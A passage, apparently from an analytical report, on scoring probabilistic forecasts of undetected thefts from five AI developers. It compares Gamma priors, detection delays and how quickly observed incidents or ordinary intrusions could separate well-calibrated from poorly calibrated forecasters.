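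Scoring forecasts over time has the same weakness, because an analyst who badly misjudges q can score as well as one who has it right. Suppose the analyst forecasts whether a theft from any of the five developers will come to light next year, whenever it began. With the Jeffreys prior and the long delay, the forecast is 13% whatever the value of q. A lower q raises the estimated number of thefts and reduces the share that surface, and the two effects cancel exactly.

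Scores can distinguish between priors, though slowly. If every theft is eventually detected and the long delay applies, Gamma(1, 50) gives a 7% chance that a theft comes to light next year, and Gamma(2, 10) gives 30%. A year in which no theft came to light would favour Gamma(1, 50) by only 1.3 to 1, and five such years would favour it by 2.9 to 1. A theft that came to light next year would favour Gamma(2, 10) by more than 4 to 1.

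Forecasts of ordinary intrusions could be checked sooner than forecasts of thefts by elite intelligence services. At the incident table's rate, five developers would have about three clear compromises every two years, so readers could tell within a few years whose forecasts were too high or too low. Forecasters could publish both, although accuracy on ordinary intrusions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting elite thefts.
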